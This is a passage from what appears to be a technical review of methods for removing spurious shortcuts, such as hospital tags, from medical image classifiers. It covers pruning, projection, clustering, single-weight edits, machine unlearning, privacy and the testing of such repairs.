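In the example, one component is the sum of the two neurons and the other is their difference, each divided by √2. The sum depends only on the lesion. It has a mean square of 2 on the clean images and keeps 95% of its strength. The difference depends only on the tag, so it is always zero on these images, and PCA-EGEM removes it completely without needing an example of the tag.

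Pruning works only if the network has a combination of neurons that responds to the tag but not the lesion. If its only feature were 0.4·lesion + 1.2·tag, pruning would weaken both parts by the same proportion.

### Tests with hidden artifacts

Linhardt and colleagues tested pruning on image classifiers with known artifacts. They edited the classifiers using 700 correctly classified, artifact-free images per category, repeating images where a category had too few. They then compared accuracy on clean test images with accuracy on the same images with the artifact pasted onto them.

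| Task | Artifact | Share of affected category in training | Result with PCA-EGEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Three pixels in a corner | 70% of eights | Almost equal accuracy with and without the artifact |
| Skin lesions | Coloured patch | 1.5% of moles | More than 10 points higher with the artifact |
| Cartons and similar objects | Watermark and web address | 43.8% of cartons | Best method with the artifact in two of three tasks |
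| Mountain bikes and tandems | Grey frame | 2.8% of mountain bikes | No improvement with the artifact |

The original digit classifier lost about 30% of its accuracy when every image had the corner pixels. All the methods, including ordinary fine-tuning and retraining only the last layer, recovered most of this loss. The skin lesion task was harder. No method completely removed the effect of the patches, and only PCA-EGEM improved accuracy on the altered images by more than ten points without losing accuracy on clean ones.

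Fine-tuning every layer improved accuracy on clean skin images but hardly changed it on images with patches. This agrees with the argument that training leaves unused directions unchanged, but it is a weak test of fine-tuning because Linhardt and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000001 for this task, and small learning rates tend to preserve shortcuts. Retraining the last layer may have failed because clean and altered skin images were easiest to tell apart in the early layers, which a new last layer cannot change.

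The results for everyday objects are less certain, because each task had only 100 test images, plus mirrored copies. In the mountain bike task, the frame had little effect on the original model, so pruning had little to repair.

A separate test on digits compared different kinds of artifact, including blur and a colour change. The channel-by-channel version handled the corner pixels well but lost accuracy on the other artifacts, while PCA-EGEM performed well on all of them. This matters for scanner differences, which can affect the whole image and many neurons at once.

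Linhardt and colleagues also tested PCA-EGEM on a language model that classified film reviews. They added the same sentence to 25% of the positive reviews in its training data. When they later added it to every test review, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA-EGEM removed nearly all of the model's reliance on the sentence, raising accuracy on the altered reviews to 88.8%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by about two points to 90.1%.

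A hospital also has to decide how strongly to prune, without any tagged images to test on. Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest pruning that lowered accuracy on clean validation images by no more than 5%, and recommend a limit between 1% and 5%. On the digits, the 5% limit lowered accuracy by about four points unnecessarily, because a limit of 0% would have removed the shortcut just as well.

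### Valid signs missing from the clean data

Pruning has a serious clinical drawback because it treats a valid sign of disease that is missing from the clean images the same way as an unused shortcut. Suppose a channel responds with a strength of 1 to a rare sign that appears in one image in a thousand, and with 0 otherwise. The channel's mean squared activation is 0.001, so with λ = 0.1 it keeps only 1% of its strength. For the channel to keep half its strength, the sign would have to appear in one image in ten.

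If one patient in a thousand has a rare sign, a random set of 700 patients has about a 50% chance of including no one with it. Using only correctly classified images makes this worse because it excludes the difficult cases in which unusual signs may matter most.

The accuracy limit offers little protection. If a disease affects 2% of the validation patients, the edited model could miss every one of them and stay within a 5% limit. If a disease is absent from the validation set, failing to detect it will not lower the score.

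Linhardt and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in a model that detected blond hair in the CelebA collection of celebrity faces. They edited the model with 200 clear examples each of blond and non-blond hair. Pruning reduced its use of shirt collars as evidence against blond hair, and the model then detected more of the blond men and blond people wearing neckties. But it detected fewer of the blond people who wore hats or appeared in blurred photographs, where the hair was hard to see. The original model had probably used weaker clues in those pictures, such as make-up. These clues were not valid signs of hair colour, so the test shows only part of the risk. None of the experiments measured the loss of a valid medical sign.

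A hospital can reduce the risk by adding images of rare but important diseases to the clean set. It can also keep the original model and compare its predictions with the edited model's, as Linhardt and colleagues suggest. A radiologist could review any case where the predictions differ, since pruning may have removed either a shortcut or a real sign of disease.

### Projecting out a known artifact

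A hospital that knows about the tag can make a more targeted edit. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which represents an artifact as a direction in a layer's activations. The gradient penalty RR-ClArC uses such a direction during training. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the direction from the activations each time the model processes an image:

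a′ = a − v · vᵀ(a − z)

Here v is the artifact's direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the artifact. vᵀ(a − z) measures how far an image's activation a is from that average along v. Subtracting this difference gives every image the same value along v, so later layers cannot use that direction to tell images apart. PCA-EGEM does the same to a component that never varies in the clean images, but does not require knowing what the component represents.

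P-ClArC often needs no further training. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) contrasts it with Augmentive ClArC, which adds the artifact to every image's activations during fine-tuning. The artifact then no longer distinguishes between diagnoses, so the later layers learn to ignore it.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend estimating the direction by dividing the covariance between the activations and the artifact label by the variance of the label. For yes-or-no labels, this equals the difference in average activations between images with and without the artifact, as in a gradient penalty. Here too, all the images should have the same diagnosis.

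The two-input model with a lesion and a tag shows how much this estimate matters. Fine-tuning on untagged images left it with a lesion weight of 1 and a tag weight of 1.2. The table shows the disease scores after projection, with z = 0.

| Direction removed (lesion, tag) | Sick patient, no tag | Healthy patient, hospital A's tag |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +0.2 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | +0.06 | −0.11 |
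| (0.71, 0.71) | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Removing the exact tag direction corrects the false positive and doesn't affect the untagged patient. Removing a direction that includes some of the lesion reduces both scores almost to zero. Removing a direction 45 degrees from the tag direction leaves the false positive and makes the model miss the sick patient.

In practice, the estimated direction can be far from exact. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) added light reflections to photographs of skin lesions and compared the resulting change in a network's activations with the estimated direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged 0.62 when they estimated the direction from matched pairs of images and 0.47 when they used existing photographs with and without reflections. Both averages are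 below 0.71, the similarity of directions 45 degrees apart. Much of the mismatch may lie in directions that don't affect the diagnosis, so these figures alone don't predict how much harm a projection will do.

But the reflection direction overlapped with real features of the skin. Photographs with pale skin or white patches had high values along it even when they had no reflections. Removing the direction therefore also removes information about the skin.

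### Correcting only the affected images

To limit this damage, Bareeva and colleagues apply the projection only under certain conditions, a method they call reactive ClArC. The software first runs the model as usual, then applies the projection if the condition is met. The condition can be that the predicted diagnosis is linked to the artifact, that a separate detector finds the artifact, or both. The diagnosis condition also helps when a feature is misleading for one category but useful for another. For example, stripes may come from hurdles in pictures of horses but are real evidence for a zebra.

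Bareeva and colleagues tested these variants on ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. They corrected for three artifacts that occur naturally in the dataset: plasters, skin markings and reflections. In a second test, they added a reflection to every image. The table gives overall accuracy in percent. They do not report worst-group accuracy, so accuracy on the images with reflections is the closest substitute.

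| Network and test images | No correction | Projection on every image | If the diagnosis is linked | If linked and detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| ResNet-18, reflections | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 50.3 |
| VGG-16, clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| VGG-16, reflections | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 84.4 |
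| EfficientNet-B0, reflections | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 63.0 |

Projecting every image lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 16 to 34 points. EfficientNet-B0 probably almost stopped distinguishing between lesions. Its F1 score was only 8.5% both with and without reflections, the same score a model would get by giving every patient the most common of the eight diagnoses. Its nearly equal accuracy in the two tests is therefore not good evidence of a successful repair.

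Conditional projection avoided most of this damage. Conditioning on the predicted diagnosis gave the largest accuracy gains on images with reflections for two of the three networks, and lowered accuracy on clean images by zero to seven points. Adding the detector preserved clean accuracy better overall, but the detector missed some reflections. With the detector, VGG-16's accuracy on the altered images rose from 20.1% to only 27.4%, compared with 47.7% without it.

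A hospital would also have to choose which layer to edit, and may have too few unusual cases to choose well. Delzer and Bender compared several remedies on small, heavily skewed datasets and found that a shortage of such cases made validation data unreliable for selecting models and settings. Methods based on explanations, including P-ClArC, generally did better than the others. But the most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds generated images to the training data.

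### Finding spurious features by clustering

A hospital may have images with the artifact but no labels showing which ones have it. To find them, *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) averages the network's features for each category and looks for images that lie closer to another category's average than to their own. If the spurious feature is strong enough, these are the images that break its usual link to a category.

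For example, suppose the lesion feature is +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. The tag feature is +1.2 at hospital A and −1.2 at hospital B, and the tag matches the diagnosis in 90% of patients. The average tag and lesion features are then 0.96 and 1 for sick patients, and −0.96 and −1 for healthy ones. A sick patient at hospital B, with features of −1.2 and 1, is closer to the healthy average, so the method places this patient in a separate group.

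It then averages each group and takes the midpoint. For sick patients, the midpoint of (1.2, 1) and (−1.2, 1) is (0, 1), which contains the lesion but no tag. Next, the method learns to scale and offset each feature so that every image moves towards the midpoint for its category. This suppresses the tag feature and preserves the lesion feature. Finally, the method trains a new last layer equally on typical and unusual images.

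The grouping fails if the tag is weaker. With tag values of +1 and −1, the sick patient at hospital B would lie closer to the sick average, and the method would not flag the patient as unusual. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The method could also misclassify a sick patient with a faint lesion as one with a misleading tag, because both lie close to the healthy average.

Li and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, classifying each as ill or not ill. The table gives accuracy in percent. Only Group DRO needs group labels.

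| Method | Worst group | All patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.2 | 89.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 60.4 | 75.2 |
| *Let Samples Speak* | 70.2 | 81.9 |
| Group DRO | 74.5 | 78.9 |

The method more than doubled worst-group accuracy and came close to Group DRO, but overall accuracy fell by nearly eight points. The test doesn't show that the method removed a particular shortcut, because Li and colleagues took the patient groups from an existing benchmark and did not specify a spurious feature. The heat maps shifted from medical devices to the lungs and other relevant areas, but this is weaker evidence than a test that adds or removes a device.

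Much of the benefit may come from the new last layer. On Waterbirds, the bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. Training a new last layer on the two groups raised it to 86.9% without changing the features, and the full method reached 91.4%. The edit takes only seconds, but it requires images that break the pattern, so it cannot help a hospital whose images all lack the tag.

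### Changing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change just one last-layer weight for each category. To choose it, they copy the model and train the copy's last layer to recognise the spurious feature, such as a water background. They then score each connection by its activation and by how strongly changing it would affect the loss, and favour connections specific to that feature. In the original model, they replace the highest-scoring weight w_j with

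f(w_j) = −(‖w‖² − w_j² + 1) / w_j

where w is the list of weights for the category. The new list, with −1 added at the end, is at right angles to the old one with the same addition. If the weights are 2 and 1, for example, the formula replaces the 2 with −1. The products of the old and new entries are −2, 1 and 1, which add up to zero.

A full replacement is often too strong, so Hakemi and colleagues mix the old and new values:

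new weight = r · f(w_j) + (1 − r) · w_j

With r = 0.1, the weight of 2 becomes 1.7. The formula always gives f(w_j) the opposite sign to w_j, so a large enough edit makes the neuron count against the category it used to support. The edited neuron may then cancel the effect of others that respond to the same feature.

Hakemi and colleagues tested the removal of spurious features only on everyday photographs. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs in different indoor and outdoor settings. Each average below is the worst-group accuracy plus the reported gap.

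| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3 | 93.2 | 99.7 | 95.1 |
| CelebA hair colour | 48.8 | 84.9 | 95.9 | 90.3 |
| MetaShift | 62.1 | 78.3 | 72.9 | 78.4 |

These gains are large for such a small edit, and similar to those from retraining the whole last layer. But the method needs a lot of data for something so simple. The copy has to learn the spurious feature from labelled images, and Hakemi and colleagues used 16,788 of them for Waterbirds. They also chose r based on the accuracy of the worst group, which requires labels for both the category and the spurious feature on at least some images.

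The edit can fail if two patterns share features. In a test with handwritten digits, a network sorted them into odd and even, and the researchers tried to remove its ability to recognise one digit at a time. This worked for every digit except 3, probably because an 8 has almost all the features of a 3. A faint scar and an early tumour could present a similar problem on an X-ray.

### Shortcuts encoded in several places

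An edit can also fail because other parts of the network still carry the spurious feature. Bareeva and colleagues tested this with computer-generated pictures of two kinds of bird. In the training data, some birds of the first kind had a green box beside them and were labelled as the second kind. The trained EfficientNet-B0 correctly classified 99.4% of birds without the box, but only 6.1% of those with it. Projecting out the box's direction lowered these figures to 91.6% and 3.0%, so the box still caused errors.

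Most likely, the box affected the network in more than one direction, or the estimated direction was wrong. The skin-lesion results suggest the same problem, since the reflections in ResNet-18 still received 19.0% of the importance in LRP heat maps after projection, down from 23.9%. Bareeva and colleagues conclude that removing one direction may not be enough. Redundancy could also explain why switching off attention heads barely changed Muhumuza and Kalenzi's X-ray classifiers, although those classifiers may never have used the printed text.

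Conditional projection scored much better for ResNet-18 on the bird pictures, raising accuracy with the box from 12.1% to 97.0% and lowering accuracy without it only from 98.8% to 97.6%. But the reported F1 scores imply that every test bird with a box was of the first kind, and that projecting every image made the network classify nearly all birds as that kind. The conditional version could therefore score well by choosing the first kind whenever it detected a box, without recognising the bird.

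Projecting out more directions should remove more of a redundant shortcut, but it also damages useful features more. In another test, with ten kinds of bird and ten background objects as artifacts, Bareeva and colleagues projected out all ten directions together. VGG-16's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.8% to 4.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Applying the projection only when needed kept accuracy at 91.8%. In Kauffmann and colleagues' repair of CLIP, removing five text-sensitive feature maps helped, but removing twenty did harm. Features that separate the artifact from anatomy more cleanly, such as the entries of a sparse autoencoder, might allow narrower edits.

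## Machine unlearning and its limits for shortcuts

Machine unlearning starts from training examples rather than from a feature or a part of the network. Developers choose a forget set, such as all the X-rays with a hospital's tag, and try to remove the influence of those examples from the model. Researchers developed most of the methods for privacy, since the law can require a company to delete a person's data after a model has learned from it. A shortcut is harder to remove because it may come from thousands of images, and a hospital that uses a pre-trained model rarely has any of them.

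### Exact and approximate unlearning

Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset D and must later make it forget a set of images S. The obvious solution is to retrain from scratch on D without S. Training involves chance, such as random starting weights, so retraining can produce many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as the retrained ones.

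Approximate unlearning tries to come close to that distribution at a lower cost. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a standard definition. For every set R of possible models,

P(retrained model in R) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearned model in R) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a closer match. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if 20% of retrained models would miss a certain tumour, between 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearned models would miss it. Guarantees of this kind exist mainly for linear and similarly simple models. For deep networks, researchers usually compare the accuracy of unlearned and retrained models.

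An unlearned model may still classify the forgotten images correctly. A model retrained without those images can do the same, because it has learned to recognise pneumonia from other X-rays.

### Four unlearning methods

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated) training, which reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. The developer splits the training set into shards and trains a separate model on each, adding the shard's data one slice at a time and saving the model's weights before each addition. The models' predictions are combined to classify a new image. To remove a training image's influence, the developer loads the weights saved before its slice was added and repeats the training from there without the image. The other models don't need retraining because they weren't trained on that image.

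Suppose 100,000 X-rays are split into 10 shards of 10 slices each. Forgetting one X-ray from a final slice means retraining only the last stage of one model. Forgetting 1,000 X-rays scattered at random would almost certainly affect the first slice of every shard, so all ten models would need retraining from the start. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists this retraining burden among SISA's limitations.

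A developer could put all of one hospital's images in a single shard and later remove their influence by dropping the model trained on that shard. But the developer must plan this before training, because SISA cannot be added to a network already trained in the usual way.

An influence-based update estimates how the weights would have differed without the forget set, then changes them in one step:

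θ_new = θ + H⁻¹ · Σ ∇L(z)

The sum covers every forgotten image z, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of that image's loss. H contains the second derivatives of the total loss on the remaining images, which describe how sharply the loss curves.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w for every patient. Its training values are 1, 1, 1 and 5, so half squared loss is lowest at their average, w = 2. To forget the 5, the update uses that value's gradient, 2 − 5 = −3, and H = 3 for the three remaining values. The new weight is 2 + (−3)/3 = 1, exactly what retraining on the remaining values would give.

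For a deep network the result is only an estimate, because the curvature changes with the weights. H would also have 49 trillion entries for a network with seven million weights, so software approximates the calculation or updates only the last layers.

SCRUB, from *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), uses two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed. The other, the student, learns to disagree with the teacher on the forget set and agree with it everywhere else. In simplified form, training minimises

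L = average over remaining images of [a · d(x) + L_task(x)] − average over forgotten images of d(x)

where L_task is the ordinary classification loss and a is a chosen weight. The distance between the two models' predictions is

d(x) = Σ_k p_k · log(p_k / q_k)

where p_k and q_k are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to category k. If both give pneumonia a probability of 90%, d is 0. If the student moves to 50%, d rises to 0.37.

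In SCRUB's experiments, only moving the student away from the teacher on the forget set also damaged predictions for the remaining images, so the loss includes other terms. The student can also move too far and make more errors on the forgotten images than a retrained model would. SCRUB can correct this by returning to an earlier version of the student.

SalUn changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set, the images the model should forget. It calculates the gradient of the loss on these images and marks the weights with the largest gradients. It then gives the images random labels and fine-tunes only the marked weights, as *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) describes.

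### Matching predictions with different features

An unlearned model can match a retrained one's predictions but rely on different features. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves that some methods can leave in place a shortcut that retraining would remove.

In one example, a shortcut matches the label in every image. A second, useful feature contradicts the label in the forget set but matches it in the remaining images. These matches and contradictions cancel in the full dataset, so the original model learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without the forget set learns the useful feature, and the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison. Successful unlearning therefore has to add a feature that the original model never had.

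Fine-tuning the original model on random labels for the forget set does not achieve this. The strength of the shortcut relative to the useful feature approaches

(1 − ε) / (2ε)

where ε is now the forget set's share of the data. If that share is 1%, the shortcut ends up 49.5 times as strong as the useful feature, even with further fine-tuning on the remaining images. Another method, gradient ascent, increases the loss on the forget set. It does reach the right balance of features, but can take almost as long as retraining. The example is contrived, because the useful feature has to be about ten times larger in the forgotten 1% than elsewhere.

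Dolgova and colleagues also tested eight methods for removing the influence of 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images from a small vision transformer. They then froze each network and trained a new last layer to recognise flowers. The network retrained without the removed images reached 90.3% accuracy, compared with 80.4% after SalUn and 75.5% after fine-tuning on random labels. A hospital that adds its own last layer to an unlearned foundation model could lose accuracy in the same way. The original network scored 89.7%, so a method could do well on this test by changing almost nothing.

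### Forgetting examples and forgetting a behaviour

Even perfect unlearning of a forget set may not remove a shortcut. Suppose 10,000 pre-training images have a tag that matches the diagnosis, and an audit finds 1,000 of them. Retraining without those 1,000 leaves 9,000 images from which the model can learn the same shortcut.

Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour. Unlearning in their sense should produce a model that matches one retrained without any example of the behaviour, including examples that the audit missed. If the forget set contains every example of the behaviour, the two goals are the same.

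The difference is clearest for images that have little influence on their own. The memorisation score of an image x with label y is

mem(x) = P(correct on x if trained with x) − P(correct on x if trained without x)

A tagged X-ray might score only 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01, because the model learns the same thing from thousands of similar images. Correctly untraining that X-ray leaves the model almost unchanged, but removing the shortcut would require a large change.

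Even if every tagged image could be found, removing them all would also remove real evidence of disease. In the first section's invented table of 1,000 patients, 180 of the 200 pneumonia patients have the printed word in their X-rays. A model retrained without any image containing the word could not learn to rely on it, but would have only 20 pneumonia cases to learn from, whereas reweighting the groups would keep all 200.

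A scanner's contrast or noise may affect every image from a hospital, so unlearning the affected images would mean unlearning all of that hospital's images. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition of unlearning to behaviours that come from a well-defined subset of the data, which excludes some visual cues.

### Corrective unlearning with partly identified data

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues tested how well unlearning works when a team has found only some of the harmful training images. In one test, they turned a few corner pixels white in 1% of the training images and gave those images the same label. In another, they swapped the labels of half the images in two categories, such as cats and dogs. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the altered images and measured accuracy on new images that had the white pixels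 or came from the swapped categories.

With the white pixels, retraining without the identified images failed even when the team had found 80% of the altered images, which left only 100 undetected among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. SCRUB and ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data also did poorly. With the swapped labels, retraining improved steadily as the team identified more images.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the remaining images. It removed the effect of the pixels when the team had found only 10% of the altered images. It took under two minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining, but lowered accuracy on unaffected images by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100.

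SSD did not help at all with swapped labels. A few weights mattered far more than the rest for the white pixels, but the confusion between cats and dogs was spread more evenly across the network. A scanner difference that affects the whole image could be similarly hard to isolate.

Goel and colleagues repeated the white-pixel test on PCam, a collection of lymph-node images labelled by whether they contain cancer. Retraining again needed most of the altered images, while SSD worked with few. This time SCRUB also did well with few, because with only two possible labels, pushing the model away from the wrong one pushed it towards the right one.

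This advantage could be harmful with a natural shortcut, because the labels in the forget set are usually correct. A tagged X-ray labelled "pneumonia" often shows pneumonia. If SCRUB moves the model away from that answer, the model may learn to classify sick patients as healthy. The experiments with planted triggers therefore do not show that the same methods would safely remove a model's reliance on a hospital tag.

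### Improvements to corrective unlearning

Later methods do less damage or find more of the harmful data. *Potion* (2024) strengthens SSD gradually and uses the model's accuracy on the identified images to decide when to stop. This reduced the accuracy loss from 5.68% with SSD to 1.41%. *Delta-Influence* (2024) traces the training images responsible from as little as one affected test image. Retraining without them removed several kinds of planted trigger.

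*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains many of the differences between unlearning methods by how regular the harmful examples are. Random labelling errors have little in common, while images with the same trigger are highly regular. Missing a few labelling errors mostly affects only those images, but a few missed images with a trigger can teach the model to respond to it everywhere. A hospital tag is more like a trigger than a random labelling error, so missing even a few tagged images is more serious than missing a few labelling errors.

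REM directs the harmful pattern into a part of the network that it later deletes. It first adds new neurons and uses the images identified as harmful to suppress the pattern in the original neurons. It then trains the enlarged network on all the data, including any harmful images that nobody identified. During this stage, every identified image uses the same group of new neurons, which makes that group more likely to learn the pattern. Finally, REM removes all the new neurons.

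The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, after the researchers altered 1,000 training images. The averages cover random label errors, swapped categories and a trigger, with 10% to 100% of the altered images identified.

| Method | Altered images, correct label | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 |
| SCRUB | 47.1 | 90.7 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 |
| Retraining without identified images | 53.6 | 90.5 |
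| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 |

REM corrected many more of the altered images than retraining did, without reducing accuracy on clean ones. Potion did well on triggers, but its averages are low because it badly damaged the network in the other tests. Schoepf and colleagues assume access to all the training data, so a hospital with only a downloaded model could not use REM. They also give the altered images wrong labels, which leaves the problem of shortcuts in correctly labelled images unsolved.

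### Removing bias with pairs of images

*Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces FMD, a method that uses influence-based updates to target a known bias. FMD first measures the bias with a counterfactual test, such as changing the colour of a digit. It then estimates how much each training image contributes to the bias and unlearns the images that contribute most.

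FMD can also work without the original training data. The team makes pairs of images from a small outside collection, and the update becomes

θ_new = θ + H⁻¹ · Σ (∇L(c) − ∇L(c̄))

where c is an image that fits the shortcut and c̄ is its counterpart with the attribute changed. The update imitates removing c from the training data and putting c̄ in its place.

In the two-input model, fine-tuning on untagged images left a lesion weight of 1 and a tag weight of 1.2. Suppose c is a sick patient's X-ray with hospital A's tag, and c̄ is the same X-ray with hospital B's tag. With logistic loss, c's gradient minus c̄'s is +0.45 for the lesion weight and −0.65 for the tag weight. Ignoring H, one update changes the weights to 1.45 and 0.55, so the model relies more on the lesion and less on the tag. Swapping the two images would strengthen the shortcut, so the team has to know which one fits the shortcut.

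On the CelebA faces, the researchers unlearned the link between sex and blond hair. Accuracy is in percent, and a bias of 0 means the predictions did not depend on sex.

| Method | Worst group | Average | Bias | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.4 | 94.9 | 0.42 | – |
| Group DRO | 84.4 | 92.9 | 0.32 | 8 hours |
| FMD | 87.2 | 93.4 | 0.07 | 3 minutes |

FMD was much faster because it started from a trained model and changed only the last layer. Its worst-group accuracy is close to the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached by retraining the last layer on balanced faces. Like that method, FMD as tested leaves the features unchanged, so a model could still respond to sex if a later team adds a new last layer.

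The data requirements are modest but specific. For the faces, the researchers matched each of 200 examples with a similar face of the opposite sex. The two faces in each pair belonged to different people, so they differed in more than sex. The researchers took the examples from the test collection. If a hospital used outside images, they might match its patients less closely.

In a simpler test with coloured digits, outside pairs raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.4%, almost as much as the original training images did (90.7%). On a harder version with a deep network, changing one layer gave 71.2% accuracy and changing three gave only 61.5%, so larger edits were not always better. None of these tests used medical images.

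### Unlearning in medical imaging

Most published tests of unlearning in medical imaging measure whether a model can forget chosen images or patients. Falcao and Cordeiro (2025), in *Análise de Desaprendizado de Máquina em Modelos de Classificação de Imagens Médicas*, applied SalUn to three public collections of small images, showing tissue, abdominal organs and blood cells. They report performance close to that of full retraining.

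*Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) addresses a problem closer to shortcuts. Its method can make a model forget either individual images or a whole distribution, and is motivated partly by hospitals gradually retiring imaging devices. A team could try to make a model forget all the images from an old scanner, but the model might also lose what it learned about disease from them.

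Forgetting one patient can easily affect others because medical scans look so alike. *Erase to Enhance* (2024), which applies unlearning to MRI reconstruction, cites earlier work that found a patient's images harder to forget than examples in other vision tasks. The 8.9-point loss with SSD on CIFAR-10 shows how much unlearning can hurt performance on the remaining data, even with everyday photographs.

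As with pruning, average accuracy can hide a large drop for patients with a rare disease. *GRIN+* (2026) proposes an unlearning method for imbalanced medical data, but any method would need a separate check on each important group of patients.

Researchers are beginning to study unlearning in large pre-trained medical models. *To forget is to preserve* (2026) tested several approximate methods for making a network forget individual patients. The network outlines structures in a scan and comes from Med3D, a family of models pre-trained on 3D scans of many organs. The study measures the trade-off between forgetting and clinical usefulness partly with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and correct regions divided by their combined size. A good result would show that the model had forgotten a patient and could still outline organs, but not that it had stopped relying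 on scanner-specific cues.

### Privacy as a separate goal

A model can leak private information about one patient without having a shortcut. In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized* (ICML 2026), Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues audited what fine-tuned medical foundation models memorise. They chose test examples called canaries, then trained one model with each canary and an otherwise identical model without it. If the model trained with the canary had a much lower loss on it than the other model, it had memorised the canary.

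Memorisation occurred with every combination of network and dataset tested. The rarest category was not the most memorised, contrary to what earlier work outside medicine had suggested. How distinctive an image looked also affected memorisation. On a balanced dataset, changing images to greyscale raised the memorisation score from 0.004 to 0.480. In another test, the same change raised memorisation in one category and lowered it in a similarly rare one, so greyscale did not make every image easier to memorise.

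DP-LoRA reduced memorisation by adding noise while training small adapters. The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much one patient's data can change the distribution of trained models. At ε = 1, DP-LoRA reduced leakage from the most memorised category by 90%, while accuracy on focused diagnostic tasks remained usable. The protection came from the noise, not from training fewer weights.

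This protection does little against a shortcut, because a model can learn one from many patients without memorising any of them. In the simplest form of differential privacy, a guarantee of ε = 1 for one patient weakens to ε = 1,000 for a group of 1,000, which is too weak to matter in practice. A model could therefore protect every patient's privacy and still diagnose pneumonia from a printed tag. A model that ignores the tag could also have memorised an unusual X-ray.

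### Unlearning without the pre-training data

Most of these methods need data that a hospital doesn't have. SISA needs the shards and saved weights. SCRUB needs both the forgotten and the remaining images, and SSD needs a measure of how important each weight is to both. SalUn needs at least the forget set. *Erase to Enhance* notes that access to the full original database can be unrealistic in medical practice.

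If the shortcut comes from the hospital's own fine-tuning data, access isn't a problem. But that dataset is usually small enough for the hospital to correct it and repeat the fine-tuning, so unlearning saves little time.

For an inherited shortcut, a hospital could build a substitute forget set by pasting the tag onto its own X-rays. Researchers also use forget sets that may not have been in the training data with large language models. However, giving the pasted images random labels would be a poor way to remove the model's reliance on the tag. In the two-input model, if the tag is balanced, random labels shrink the lesion weight as quickly as the tag weight. Keeping the correct labels shrinks only the tag weight, but that is the same as training on balanced data, which is a simpler remedy.

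FMD is a better option when the hospital knows the feature and can make good pairs. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) also uses FMD to correct vision models without the original training data. The method still needs access to the model's weights, so it cannot correct a model that a company offers only as an online service. The hospital also cannot check whether the result matches retraining without the harmful images, because it has no retrained model. So testing has to focus on whether the tag still affects predictions, including after any further training.

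The developer of the foundation model is better placed to use the other methods. If a hospital found that a patient had been misdiagnosed because of a tag, it could report the case, and the developer could use a method such as *Delta-Influence* to search for the training images responsible. After the developer released a corrected model, every hospital using the old one would have to repeat its fine-tuning and clinical tests.

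## Testing whether removal has worked

After a repair, a team may claim that the network's features no longer contain information about the hospital tag, that the model no longer uses the tag, or that the model works well at a new hospital. If the first claim is true, so is the second, but a model may also ignore tag information that its features still contain. A model that ignores the tag can still do badly at a new hospital for other reasons.

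| Test | Claim it supports | What a good result can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the features | The features don't reveal the tag | Information that a better probe would find |
| Counterfactual test | The model doesn't use the tag | Rare failures, and features nobody tested |
| Worst-group accuracy | The model works for patients who break the pattern | Groups nobody recorded |
| External validation | The model works at a new hospital | A shortcut that also works there |

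### Why a probe doesn't prove use

A probe is a small classifier, usually a single linear layer, trained on a network's frozen features to predict the tag or the scanner. Suppose a repaired network has one feature for the lesion and one for the tag, and its last layer gives them weights of 1 and 0. A probe can identify the tag perfectly, even though pasting a tag onto an X-ray doesn't change the network's diagnosis.

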